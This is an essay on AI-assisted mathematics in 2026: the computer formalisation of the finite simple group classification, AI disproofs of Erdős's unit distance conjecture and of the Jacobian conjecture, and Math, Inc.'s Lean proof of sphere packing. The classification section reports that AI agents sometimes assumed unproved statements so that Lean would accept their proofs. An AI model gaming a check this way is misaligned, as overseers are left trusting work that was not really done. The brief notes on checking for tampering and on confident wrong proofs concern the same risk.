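Gorenstein wrote in the preface to a 1982 book that the proof had been complete since February 1981, though an earlier draft had said August 1980. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, dates the announcement to 1983, as many accounts do. The announcement was premature on any of these dates, because many of the results were still in preprint and the proof for the quasithin groups was only a faulty sketch. Quasithin groups are, loosely, groups too small in one technical respect for the general methods to work on them.

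Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling 1,221 pages. Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in another case that everyone had overlooked (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FormaTheoria*). Mathematicians in other fields had been citing the classification while both gaps were open.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell find it hard to call a missing thousand-page argument anything but a major error. In their view, group theorists may have had good reasons in 1980 to believe the proof had no serious errors, but they could not have known it.

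### How the specialists knew

In *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, Steingart (2012) argues that the classification depended heavily on people meeting face to face. Group theorists passed on techniques in conversation, mentored one another's graduate students and circulated preprints among themselves. Outsiders found it hard to contribute. Some theorems that everyone in the network regarded as well known had never been written down.

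Referees often could not fully follow the papers they were checking. Paul Fong reviewed a 260-page paper by Jonathan Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein for *Mathematical Reviews*, and admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and when an interviewer asked him about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Steingart concludes that the community relied on personal trust and reputation to make up for this.

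This trust persisted despite many known mistakes. Specialists called them "local errors", meaning that an expert could fix them with familiar methods and that they would not change the list. Steingart regards the acceptance of such errors as a change in the standard of proof. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call the new standard fixability, but point out that nobody had defined the line between local and serious errors. They add that no single mathematician could have fixed every error, so the proof was fixable only while people with the necessary expertise were alive and talking to one another.

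But a proof full of small mistakes might also have missed a whole group. Gorenstein answered that so many people had approached the subject from so many directions that somebody would have come across it. Thompson was less sure. When a colleague asked whether he would ever find the one missing group if St Peter would not let him into heaven until he did, Thompson said, "Absolutely not. No chance."

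Gorenstein's argument is like knowing that your country is not at war because you would have heard. It depends on somebody looking for errors, being able to find them and being willing to report them. Mathematicians who find a mistake tend to write privately to the author, so others may not hear of it. The specialists seem to have been right about the list of groups, since nobody has had to add to it, but they were wrong for more than twenty years in thinking that the proof was complete.

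Perhaps a dozen people understood in detail how the parts of the proof fitted together, and none of them could have carried out every part. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the community knew the proof collectively, much as NASA knows how to build a space shuttle although no single engineer there does. Thomas Tymoczko accepted Feit and Thompson's 255-page proof but objected that nobody had surveyed the proof of the four colour theorem. No single mathematician has surveyed the whole classification either. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites the classification as a precedent for machine proofs that nobody can fully absorb.

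### Writing it down in time

When knowledge of a proof is spread across a community, parts of it can be lost. Gorenstein warned in 1983 that without a coherent account the proof could "become lost to the living world of mathematics". Steingart calls this "uninvention", a term from a study of nuclear weapons, which argued that people could forget how to build them if all the engineers with practical experience retired. Smith, who had helped to close the quasithin gap, told Scientific American in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." The magazine described Inna Capdeboscq of the University of Warwick, then 44, as one of the few younger researchers to have studied the proof in depth.

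Gorenstein had already begun a second-generation proof in the early 1980s to remedy this. It would correct the local errors, use later ideas to simplify early papers and show how everything connects. He died before the first volume appeared in 1994. His co-authors, Richard Lyons and Solomon, carried on, and Capdeboscq joined them. They first expected 3,000 to 4,000 pages. By 2015 they were planning eleven volumes, and ten have now come out. *The state of finite simple groups* (Wu, 2024), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, reported that the last volumes were near completion and put the total at about 5,000 pages. In August 2026, Nie and colleagues still described the programme as a major undertaking.

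Even a finished series will be far too long for most mathematicians to read. It also relies on background results that it does not prove, and it has its own list of errata. But a graduate student could start at volume one and find the argument in order, which nobody could do with 500 articles. A young mathematician who spends ten years rewriting the proof of a theorem that everybody already cites is unlikely to get much credit, though, and so has little reason to start.

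### Thurston's two fields

William Thurston, who measured progress in mathematics by how well people understand it, thought he had once driven other mathematicians out of the field of foliations by proving its theorems too quickly. Foliations are ways of dividing a space into layers that fit together like the sheets of puff pastry. He published his first paper on them in 1972, and *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) describes three more from 1974 as a series of breakthroughs. He then found exactly which spaces have a foliation, and he was proving results faster than he could write them up.

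Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the study of foliations. Thurston heard that they were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was leaving little for others to prove. Some told him he was killing it, and meant this as a compliment. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and he soon moved to other subjects too. By 1994 he thought few people understood even what specialists had known in the 1970s.

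Thurston blamed two things, rather than a shortage of good questions. He had written his papers in a forbidding style, recording conclusions and assuming a background that newcomers had no way to pick up. He had also supposed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they mostly wanted to understand the subject themselves and to have theorems left to prove, since careers depend on credit for theorems.

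He behaved differently when he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class of spaces. He taught a course and wrote notes that tried to convey how he thought, rather than rushing out all the proofs. The mailing list for the notes grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars around the world worked through them, and participants often wrote back that a single section had taken them three weeks. He was slow to publish some theorems he could already prove, which left other people room to find their own proofs. Some of those proofs introduced ideas that were useful in themselves, and the field was thriving when he wrote about it.

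The first half of this story has some independent support. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) points out that the 1976 paper that supposedly finished off foliations opens with a call for further work. Thurston wrote there that his method made the foliations hard to picture and that the more geometrical methods of his predecessors deserved another look, so he already saw unfinished questions at the time. Later work also shows that the subject was not exhausted. Gaël Meigniez recently returned to Thurston's ideas and proved that in four or more dimensions, every closed space that has a foliation of the relevant kind has one in which each layer comes arbitrarily close to every point. In three dimensions, a theorem of Sergei Novikov rules this out for many spaces.

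Thurston's explanation for the exodus is harder to test because several things differed at once between the two fields. In the second, he explained more, held back more and was better known, and the subject drew on half a dozen others whose specialists already had students. Mathematicians also follow fashions, as he said himself. Nobody seems to have counted the students who left foliations or asked them why. The comparison makes it plausible that a field needs open problems and a way for newcomers to learn it, but it doesn't show how much either one mattered.

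Thurston also mentioned drawbacks. Few people worked through the harder parts of his notes until much later, and he lost touch with the subject as others took it over. He suspected losing touch was unavoidable, because a teacher who fully hands a problem over to students has to stop thinking about it.

### The check of 2026

When the entire classification was first checked by computer, some of the mathematicians who proved it were still available to answer questions. In the 2024 forum discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had thought it hopeless for people to formalise such a long proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI. Nie and colleagues formalised several of the early parts, including Feit and Thompson's theorem, in about seven months. In October 2026 Axiom, an AI mathematics company, announced that its staff and dozens of AI agents had finished formalising the first-generation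 proof in 24 days, partly by building on Nie and colleagues' code. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books as sources for the formal proof, which is 43.1 million lines long.

The agents sometimes made a task easier by assuming something that nobody had proved. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions, and the team had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on those assumptions.

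Most of the problems in the published papers were slips, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 needed more attention. One was in Aschbacher and Smith's repair of the quasithin case. A lemma there stated that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a group for which one is 1 and the other is 2. 机器之心 reports that the team could replace the equation with an inequality, but a later step relied on the equation, so they also had to extend an earlier argument.

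The most serious problem was in Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Gorenstein and the referee had been unable to follow Walter's earlier work. A non-cyclic simple group has no nontrivial normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, but the centraliser of an involution in the group may have one. If it does, the group is called unbalanced. The theorem lists the possible unbalanced simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) gives the definition for groups in general.

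Walter had assumed that a certain operation on a particular family of groups never leads outside the family. The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group of two-by-two matrices with entries from a number system of 49 elements. One symmetry of that system leaves seven of its elements unchanged. The matrices it leaves unchanged contain the smaller group PSL₂(7), which is not in Walter's family.

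The theorem was true, but this step needed a new justification. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory Solomon published in 1976. The agents used it to construct and formalise a new theorem that avoided the false step. It is debatable whether Walter's mistake was "local". Experts could help to fix it and the list did not change, but the first repair took more than looking up a familiar method, and nobody had noticed the mistake for forty years.

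The formal proof removes one of the dangers that Gorenstein and Smith had in mind. The theorem will remain certain after everyone who proved it has died, and anyone who doubts a step can trace what it depends on. But those mathematicians also knew which of the 500 papers mattered, why an argument went the way it did and which old theory might help when it failed. Students learn much of this by getting stuck and asking someone. Lyons learned the subject as Thompson's doctoral student. Newcomers would have had to ask about the theorems that were too well known to write down, but there were few newcomers, so experts seldom had a reason to explain them.

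After the formal proof was complete, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter argument that gets around Walter's mistake using first-generation methods, without the new theorem. That argument doesn't make the classification any more certain, but it is probably the version to teach.

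## Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture: machine results that people quickly understood

In May 2026 an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in the plane. In July another model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Both results were short enough for one person to read through. Within days of each announcement, mathematicians were explaining the result and building on it, mostly on blogs, forums and preprint servers.

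### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid can do better. The number 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in four ways: 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Each sum gives eight steps across the grid, depending on the signs and order of its two numbers, so a point well inside a large grid has 32 others at a distance of exactly √1105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 makes those distances 1. Multiplying 1105 by another suitable prime, such as 29, doubles the 32 to 64, but it also lengthens the steps, so the grid needs many more points. With this construction, n points give about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, for some constant c > 0. The exponent stays above 1 but falls slowly towards it as n grows.

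Erdős conjectured that the exponent tends to 1 for every arrangement. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that it cannot stay above 4/3, and nobody has lowered that bound since. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon writes that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, who edits a website on Erdős's problems, thinks most of them were trying to prove the conjecture rather than refute it.

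An internal OpenAI model refuted it by generalising the grid. If we write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, each prime in the example splits into two mirror-image factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers of length √1105, and rotating these by quarter turns gives 32 in total. The model used larger number systems, called number fields. One example consists of the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3, where a, b, c and d are fractions. This field has degree 4 because specifying a number in it takes four fractions. In a field of degree D that contains i, a prime can split into as many as D/2 pairs of factors, so with t primes there can be 2^(tD/2) ways to choose one factor from each pair.

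Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes. Because the primes get larger, the number of points grows faster than any fixed power of the number of choices. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow. The number of points and the number of choices then both grow exponentially with the degree, so the number of choices stays above a fixed power of the number of points, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

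The difficulty with this plan is that the factors in such fields are usually ideals, sets of numbers that take the place of missing factors. The model sorted products of ideals into classes. The ratio of two products in the same class corresponds to a number α, and α divided by its mirror image has length 1. If there were too many classes, each would contain too few products, so the model needed fields of growing degree in which the number of classes does not grow too fast. Number theorists already knew how to build infinite towers of such fields, using a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich. Each number in one of these fields has D/2 complex versions, which together make it a point in D-dimensional space. The construction takes the points of a lattice that lie in a bounded region and keeps one complex version of each, which is a point in the plane.

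### Nine outside readers

Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI verified the answer, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reports that an AI wrote the prompt and that an AI grading system rated the solution very likely correct before any person examined it closely. The company then sent a draft to outside mathematicians.

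Nine mathematicians wrote the *Remarks*. OpenAI approached Daniel Litt because he knew about the towers of fields, and he soon convinced himself that the proof was right. He hardly knew the unit distance problem, and Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar had never come across it. Alon had heard Erdős lecture on it. Timothy Gowers did not know enough number theory to assess the proof in detail. Together they could cover the geometry and the algebra, which few people in either field could have done alone.

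Alon and colleagues gave a shorter proof of only a few pages. The model had used many primes and had to balance their number against the size of the tower. Will Sawin realised that a single prime is enough, and the group's worked example uses the prime 101. The group also traced the ideas to earlier work on number fields. Wood complained that the AI-written paper had not properly cited some of this work.

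The mathematicians also tried to explain why people had missed the construction. Sawin showed that the obvious generalisation of the grid, to any one fixed field, gives exactly Erdős's bound, so it gives no hint that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic". Wood believed that the experts who read the model's proof could have found the counterexample in about the same time, although nobody would have had a reason to assemble them without that proof.

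OpenAI also released an account of the model's reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. Shankar noticed that the model had spent most of its effort on counterexamples, quickly trying ideas from many fields until one worked. Few human authors publish so much about their failed attempts, though the released document is a rewritten summary. It also covers only a problem that the model solved, and Wood pointed out that outsiders don't see all the times an AI system has confidently offered a wrong proof.

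### Improving the exponent

The original proof gave an exponent above 1 without specifying its value. Alon and colleagues calculated that their version gives about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. With that exponent, n would need more than 10³⁶ digits before n to this power reached 2n. On 20 May, Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014.

People unconnected to OpenAI then improved the result. The online log *Erdős unit distance exponent* records that on 21 May mlewko, a user of the Erdős Problems forum, reached 1.0318 by asking ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for a better set of primes to use in Sawin's argument. The same day, *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem*, a 3,600-word post by the blogger nor (2026), described another improvement. On the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, the user spiderduckpig changed a few primes and then part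 of the proof. Another contributor, Naslund, added several refinements and had reached 1.0358 by about 25 May.

The log lists every bound after Sawin's as unverified, so for a few days people were improving the result faster than others were checking it. It also records Sawin's proof that this general method cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, so closing the gap between that and 4/3 will need other ideas.

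The construction was soon useful elsewhere. Erdős and Szemerédi had conjectured that any finite set A of real numbers has close to |A|² different sums or close to |A|² different products. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disproved this. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that people had done almost all the work but that the unit distance proof had directly inspired them. The conjecture is still open for sets of whole numbers.

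Bloom explained both results in a blog post of 31 May, *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*. He said he still knew much less number theory than he would like, stopped where the serious number theory began, and asked readers for corrections. In early July Terence Tao published *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) on his blog, What's new. By then the AI model Mythos had produced a weaker construction that needs less number theory, in which the degree and the number of primes grow together. Tao placed it between Erdős's construction and OpenAI's, and could imagine mathematicians finding the three in that order, each as a natural modification of the one before. His account makes the jump to growing degree seem much less strange than it did in May.

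*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (July 2026) applies similar number fields to another geometric question and cites both Bloom's post and Tao's. Tao's definition of digestion requires other mathematicians to use a result in their work, and by that definition, digestion of the unit distance result was well under way within two months.

### A formula that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its rates of change, and wherever it isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original, which would mean that no two points, however far apart, land in the same place. This is easy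 to prove with one coordinate, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. The two-coordinate case is still open.

On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three coordinates, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. His post on the social network X supplied the title of an article in Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map takes (x, y, z) to (F₁, F₂, F₃), where:

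- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

This map has no inverse because it sends three different points, (1, −3/2, 13/2), (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the first point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The same arithmetic confirms the other two points.

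The determinant takes more work to check. It is calculated from a table of nine derivatives, with a row for each of F₁, F₂ and F₃ and a column for each of x, y and z. At the origin the rows are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2. At (1, 1, 0) the rows are (13, 41, 8), (30, 52, 12) and (−4, −3, −1), and the determinant is again −2. A computer algebra program can expand the general expression and confirm that every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2.

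Someone working by hand can shorten the calculation by setting x = 1 and expanding what is left in y and z. This is enough because replacing x, y and z by sx, y/s and z/s² only multiplies F₁, F₂ and F₃ by 1/s², 1/s and s, and these factors cancel in the determinant.

The Quantum Calculus post *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of code for checking the counterexample. Formal proofs were welcome but hardly necessary. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement, and others did so in Lean.

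### What Tao asked of the formula

Even after the check, the formula looks like a remarkable coincidence. The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have around 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that nobody was likely to find such a map by brute force.

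On 21 July, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he tried to explain the map with as few unexplained coincidences as possible. Others had already found a geometric explanation, which he rewrote using little algebraic geometry. He split the problem into three questions: why the map never sends nearby points to the same place, why it does so for some distant points, and why its domain is ordinary three-dimensional space rather than a more complicated shape.

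Multiplying polynomials explains how a map can send distant points to the same place while keeping nearby points apart. Let L = at + b and Q = ct² + dt + e, and map the pair (L, Q) to the product LQ. A cubic with three different roots comes from three different pairs, because any of its linear factors can serve as L. But if L and Q have no root in common, a small change in the product moves its roots only slightly. One can still tell which root belongs to L, so nearby pairs have different products.

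Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so Tao removed this freedom by requiring that a²e − abd + b²c = 1. This expression, the resultant, is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so the condition also ensures that they have no root in common. The remaining pairs form a four-dimensional shape that is not equivalent to ordinary space. Tao therefore took a three-dimensional slice by also requiring that ad + bc, the coefficient of t² in the product, equal 1.

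When a is not zero, the two equations determine d and e from a, b and c. When a = 0, they become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. So for each value of a, the solutions form a plane, and Tao found polynomial coordinates that join these planes into ordinary three-dimensional space. In those coordinates, the multiplication map is Fable's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable. The three colliding points are three ways of factoring t² − 1/4, namely 1 × (t² − 1/4), (t − 1/2)(t + 1/2) and (−t − 1/2)(−t + 1/2).

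There are essentially three kinds of slice, and only one gives ordinary space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. Still, his post shows readers what they could vary to look for other examples, such as the degrees of the polynomials or the choice of slice. The formula alone does not suggest these options.

Tao disclosed that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), an essay that calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics, describes his post as a report of AI-generated thoughts and compares him to a chess novice relaying moves between two grandmasters. That goes well beyond what Tao disclosed, and a messenger would be unlikely to pick out the one step that still lacked an explanation. Weinreich's concern about the volume of papers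 is harder to dismiss. Tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week of the announcement, many written with a lot of help from AI, and people have to read each one.

In some fields, a correct but unexplained answer would not count as a solution. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) collected 29 open problems that ask for a natural rule explaining why certain numbers appear, not an arbitrary one that only reproduces them. They point out that even a formal proof that a rule always works would not settle whether it is natural, so a mathematician still has to judge that.

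### Why people understood these results so quickly

Before OpenAI published the unit distance proof, people reorganised the model's answer and added explanations and references, and outside mathematicians simplified and strengthened the argument. Bloom considered the original proof completely valid but thought people had improved it significantly. Because of this work, several experts could explain the proof when it was announced, whereas mathematicians worked out the geometry behind Alpöge's formula only after the formula was public.

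Both conjectures were also famous enough for experts to drop other work. Litt compared the unit distance proof to Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, as a rare case where a short, clever argument settles a well-known problem. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought a student with one or two semesters of graduate number theory had the background to follow it. Newcomers could try to improve the exponent, since a forum user could change a few primes and see at once whether it went up.

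Mathematicians also had less to absorb than they would have had with a proof of either conjecture. Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, which he thought would take a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. Bloom thought mathematicians had learned from the construction how much number theory can contribute to such problems, but that it introduced none of the powerful geometric tools a proof would probably have required.

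A proof of hundreds of pages has few of these advantages. No one can test it by substituting three points, and an expert who wants to help has to work for months rather than a weekend. Wang suspected that the nine would have been less willing to check the details if the argument had been even slightly longer. They also had only one result to read, whereas OpenAI later released 372 in a single day.

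## Sphere packing: a machine-written formal proof and the shared library

In early 2026 an AI system wrote a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's 2016 theorem on the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions. Mathematicians already understood her proof and nobody doubted it, so the system only had to put it into Lean. People who had spent two years on the same task were shocked when it succeeded. They had wanted code that others could learn from and reuse, and the system's code was not yet fit for that.

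### Viazovska's proof

A point in eight-dimensional space is a list of eight numbers, and distances follow an eight-term version of Pythagoras's theorem. The densest packing of equal balls has their centres at the points of the E₈ lattice. The coordinates of each lattice point are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and they add up to an even number. The nearest lattice points are √2 apart, so the balls have radius √2/2. Each ball touches 240 others, and the whole packing fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 per cent.

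Viazovska showed that no packing does better by using a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had published in 2003. The argument for the bound is short when the centres form a lattice. We can scale the packing so that the centres are at least 1 apart. The argument uses a function f that is zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more, and whose Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves, is never negative. If we add up the values of f at all the centres, one of which is the origin, every term except f(0) is zero or negative, so the total is at most f(0). Poisson summation, a classical formula, shows that this total also equals the sum of f̂ over a second lattice, divided by V, the volume of space per ball. None of those terms is negative, so the total is at least f̂(0)/V. Therefore V is at least f̂(0)/f(0), which limits how tightly the balls can fit.

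Many functions give some limit, but the limit is exactly the density of E₈ only if f is zero at every point of the lattice, and f̂ at every point of the second lattice, except the origin. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Viazovska built a suitable function from modular forms, highly symmetric functions that number theorists study. Beyond the shortest distance, her formula contains the factor sin²(πr²/2), where r is the distance from the origin. This factor is zero whenever r² is even, and the squared distances between points of E₈ are all even.

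Other mathematicians soon used the method. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), which Viazovska co-wrote, proved that the Leech lattice gives the densest packing in 24 dimensions. Seewoo Lee later found a more algebraic proof of the inequalities at the end of Viazovska's argument. In Tao's terms, mathematicians had digested the theorem before a computer checked it.

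### Two years of work and five days

The formal project began as a way for a student, Sidharth Hariharan, to learn the proof. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, he was an undergraduate on exchange at the Swiss university EPFL when he met Viazovska after a lecture by Kevin Buzzard in November 2023. They started work in early 2024. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint, a detailed prose plan that divides a proof into pieces small enough to formalise. Lee and several others joined, and in June 2025 the team opened the project to the public. Volunteers met weekly for "packathons".

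The team welcomed AI tools. In the autumn of 2025 the company Math, Inc. reported that its system, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the code, including a contour integral that had held the team up for months. The company contributed some of these results and then stopped communicating. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

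The team checked that Gauss had not altered their definitions or tampered with Lean itself, and that it had used only Lean's standard axioms. During these checks, Gauss finished the 24-dimensional proof too.

Gauss had expanded the eight-dimensional code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days, and later editing reduced it to 60,000. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that the 24-dimensional proof took two weeks and is over 200,000 lines long, but Scientific American puts it at about 120,000. Math, Inc. (2026) gives about 200,000 lines for its whole release, so EPFL's figure probably covers both proofs.

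Gauss had far more help with the eight-dimensional proof than with the 24-dimensional one. In eight dimensions, it worked from the team's blueprint and definitions. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that for 24 dimensions the company gave Gauss only the published paper, though it could build on its eight-dimensional work.

Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, recalls in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that Hariharan arrived at his office looking pale. Another mathematician, Matthew Ballard, called what Math, Inc. had done a "drive-by proving". Avigad thought the formal proof was "close to worthless" on its own, because the theorem was never in doubt. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library for later work, and they feared that the company would declare the project finished. They had also planned to base a student's undergraduate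 thesis on part of the project.

Avigad's verdict is a little harsh. Gauss had also proved a general result about modular forms that could well be useful to others. This result was planned in the blueprint, though the packing theorem did not need it. Math, Inc. credited the team when it announced the proofs and promised to help revise the code. Poiroux told Scientific American that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences. By April the two sides had written a paper together.

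### What Mathlib asks of a contribution

Hariharan and colleagues are trying to bring Gauss's code up to the standards of Mathlib, the shared Lean library. This is a large job because a library needs much more than correct proofs. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library works. Mathlib began in 2017 and had 1.9 million lines by mid-2025.

Contributors first have to choose their definitions, which should usually be more general than their own project requires. One practical reason, given in the Lean community's *Mathlib's values*, is that many other projects depend on the library and changing a definition later can break them. A general definition is less likely to need changing. Contributors also prove the basic facts about each new definition as separate lemmas, so that later users can work with it without relying on the details of the definition.

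They then submit the code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect. Programs check that everything compiles and that no proof contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing part of a proof. Other programs, called linters, check for bad coding practices. One linter flags assumptions that a proof never uses, which sometimes shows the author that the theorem is more general than they thought.

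People review the submissions that pass. The kernel checks the logic, so reviewers can ask whether the definitions will be convenient, whether the library already has the result and where it belongs. Anyone may comment, experienced reviewers can recommend acceptance, and one of about 30 maintainers decides whether to accept the submission. Newcomers learn the craft from these comments. But most maintainers also have teaching or other duties, and in 2025 about 1,500 pull requests were open.

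After that, somebody has to keep the code working. Lean has a new version every month, and maintainers constantly rename, move and generalise existing code. When they rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months, with a warning that points to the new one. The community converted about a million lines of Mathlib in ten months when it moved the library from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is effectively a different language. They left more than 5,000 notes marking workarounds, and about 1,500 of these remained in 2025. People can only do such work on code whose purpose they can understand.

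### A correct lemma that helps nobody

Suppose that someone needs to move some brackets in the middle of a long proof and writes:

`theorem aux_17 (a b c d : ℕ) : a * b * c * d = a * (b * (c * d)) := by ring`

The kernel accepts this. But someone who later needs the same fact for matrices can't use `aux_17`, which covers only natural numbers (`ℕ`). Replacing `ℕ` with matrices would break the proof, because the `ring` tactic relies on ab = ba, which doesn't always hold for matrices. Nobody searching for the fact would guess the name `aux_17`, either.

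A library version assumes only what the argument needs, which is a multiplication where brackets don't matter. Mathematicians call a set with such a multiplication a semigroup:

`theorem mul_four_assoc {S : Type*} [Semigroup S] (a b c d : S) : a * b * c * d = a * (b * (c * d)) := by simp only [mul_assoc]`

This lemma covers numbers, matrices and the rotations of a cube. The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* uses an untidy version of it as an example of code that a reviewer would send back for faults such as missing spaces.

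Hariharan and colleagues found much the same problem throughout Gauss's code. For example, the Fourier transform of a bell curve is another bell curve, and Mathlib has a theorem that covers every width. Gauss proved the result again for just the widths it needed. It made many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them, and repeated similar passages instead of turning them into one lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. These flaws don't make the theorem less certain, but if a new version of Lean breaks a passage that appears in ten places, someone has to repair each one.

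### Who gets credit for cleaning up

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks few people will want to do this work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he argues that mathematicians create much of their value by finding the right concepts, but win jobs and prizes by proving theorems. This worked because proving a hard theorem usually meant finding new concepts too. Now an AI company can take the reward for a result and leave it in a form that nobody understands, and anyone who tidies it up afterwards gets very little.

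He had seen something similar in his own career. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He thinks that claiming the result removed everyone else's incentive to write it up.

Patrick Massot, an expert on formalisation, was even gloomier about the sphere packing episode. He had hoped that formal proofs would make mathematics easier to read, and in *Why formalize mathematics?* he imagined documents that let readers choose how much detail to see and call up background when they needed it. In a comment that Bessis quotes, he predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland that will never be able to sustain life again". He advised young people to choose less shiny projects.

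Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers. Mathlib would be the layer people can understand. The other, which he calls "Mathslop", would hold results that are certainly correct but whose proofs no human has ever understood.

His own experience is partly evidence against his view, though. He abandoned another paper because it needed hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries, but other people adopted its definitions, and a 700-page book later supplied much of what was missing. He also called Gauss's proof "orphaned", but the sphere packing team kept holding packathons and inviting volunteers to help edit it. People evidently do clean up when they care about a subject or want to use a result. But this team had already spent two years on the project, and it's much less clear that anyone would adopt machine-written code from a project they had never worked on.

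Mathlib developers Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have suggested deliberately creating two layers, with a separate library called "merely true" for AI-generated contributions. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* discusses the proposal. The separate library would take pressure off Mathlib's reviewers, who have limited time, but it would leave open who, if anyone, moves its results into Mathlib.

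### Whether AI can do the cleaning

Bessis judged that current AI models had almost no ability to tidy the code of a one-off proof into mathematics fit for a shared library, but he expects AI systems to manage this eventually.

Math, Inc. offered some contrary evidence. It used Gauss to shorten and restyle its own code, cutting it from a peak of 500,000 lines to the 200,000 it released. That is a big improvement, but a system can remove a lot of repetition and still leave a lemma about natural numbers that should be about semigroups. Hariharan and colleagues report that cutting the eight-dimensional proof from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it, and even the shorter version needed further work.

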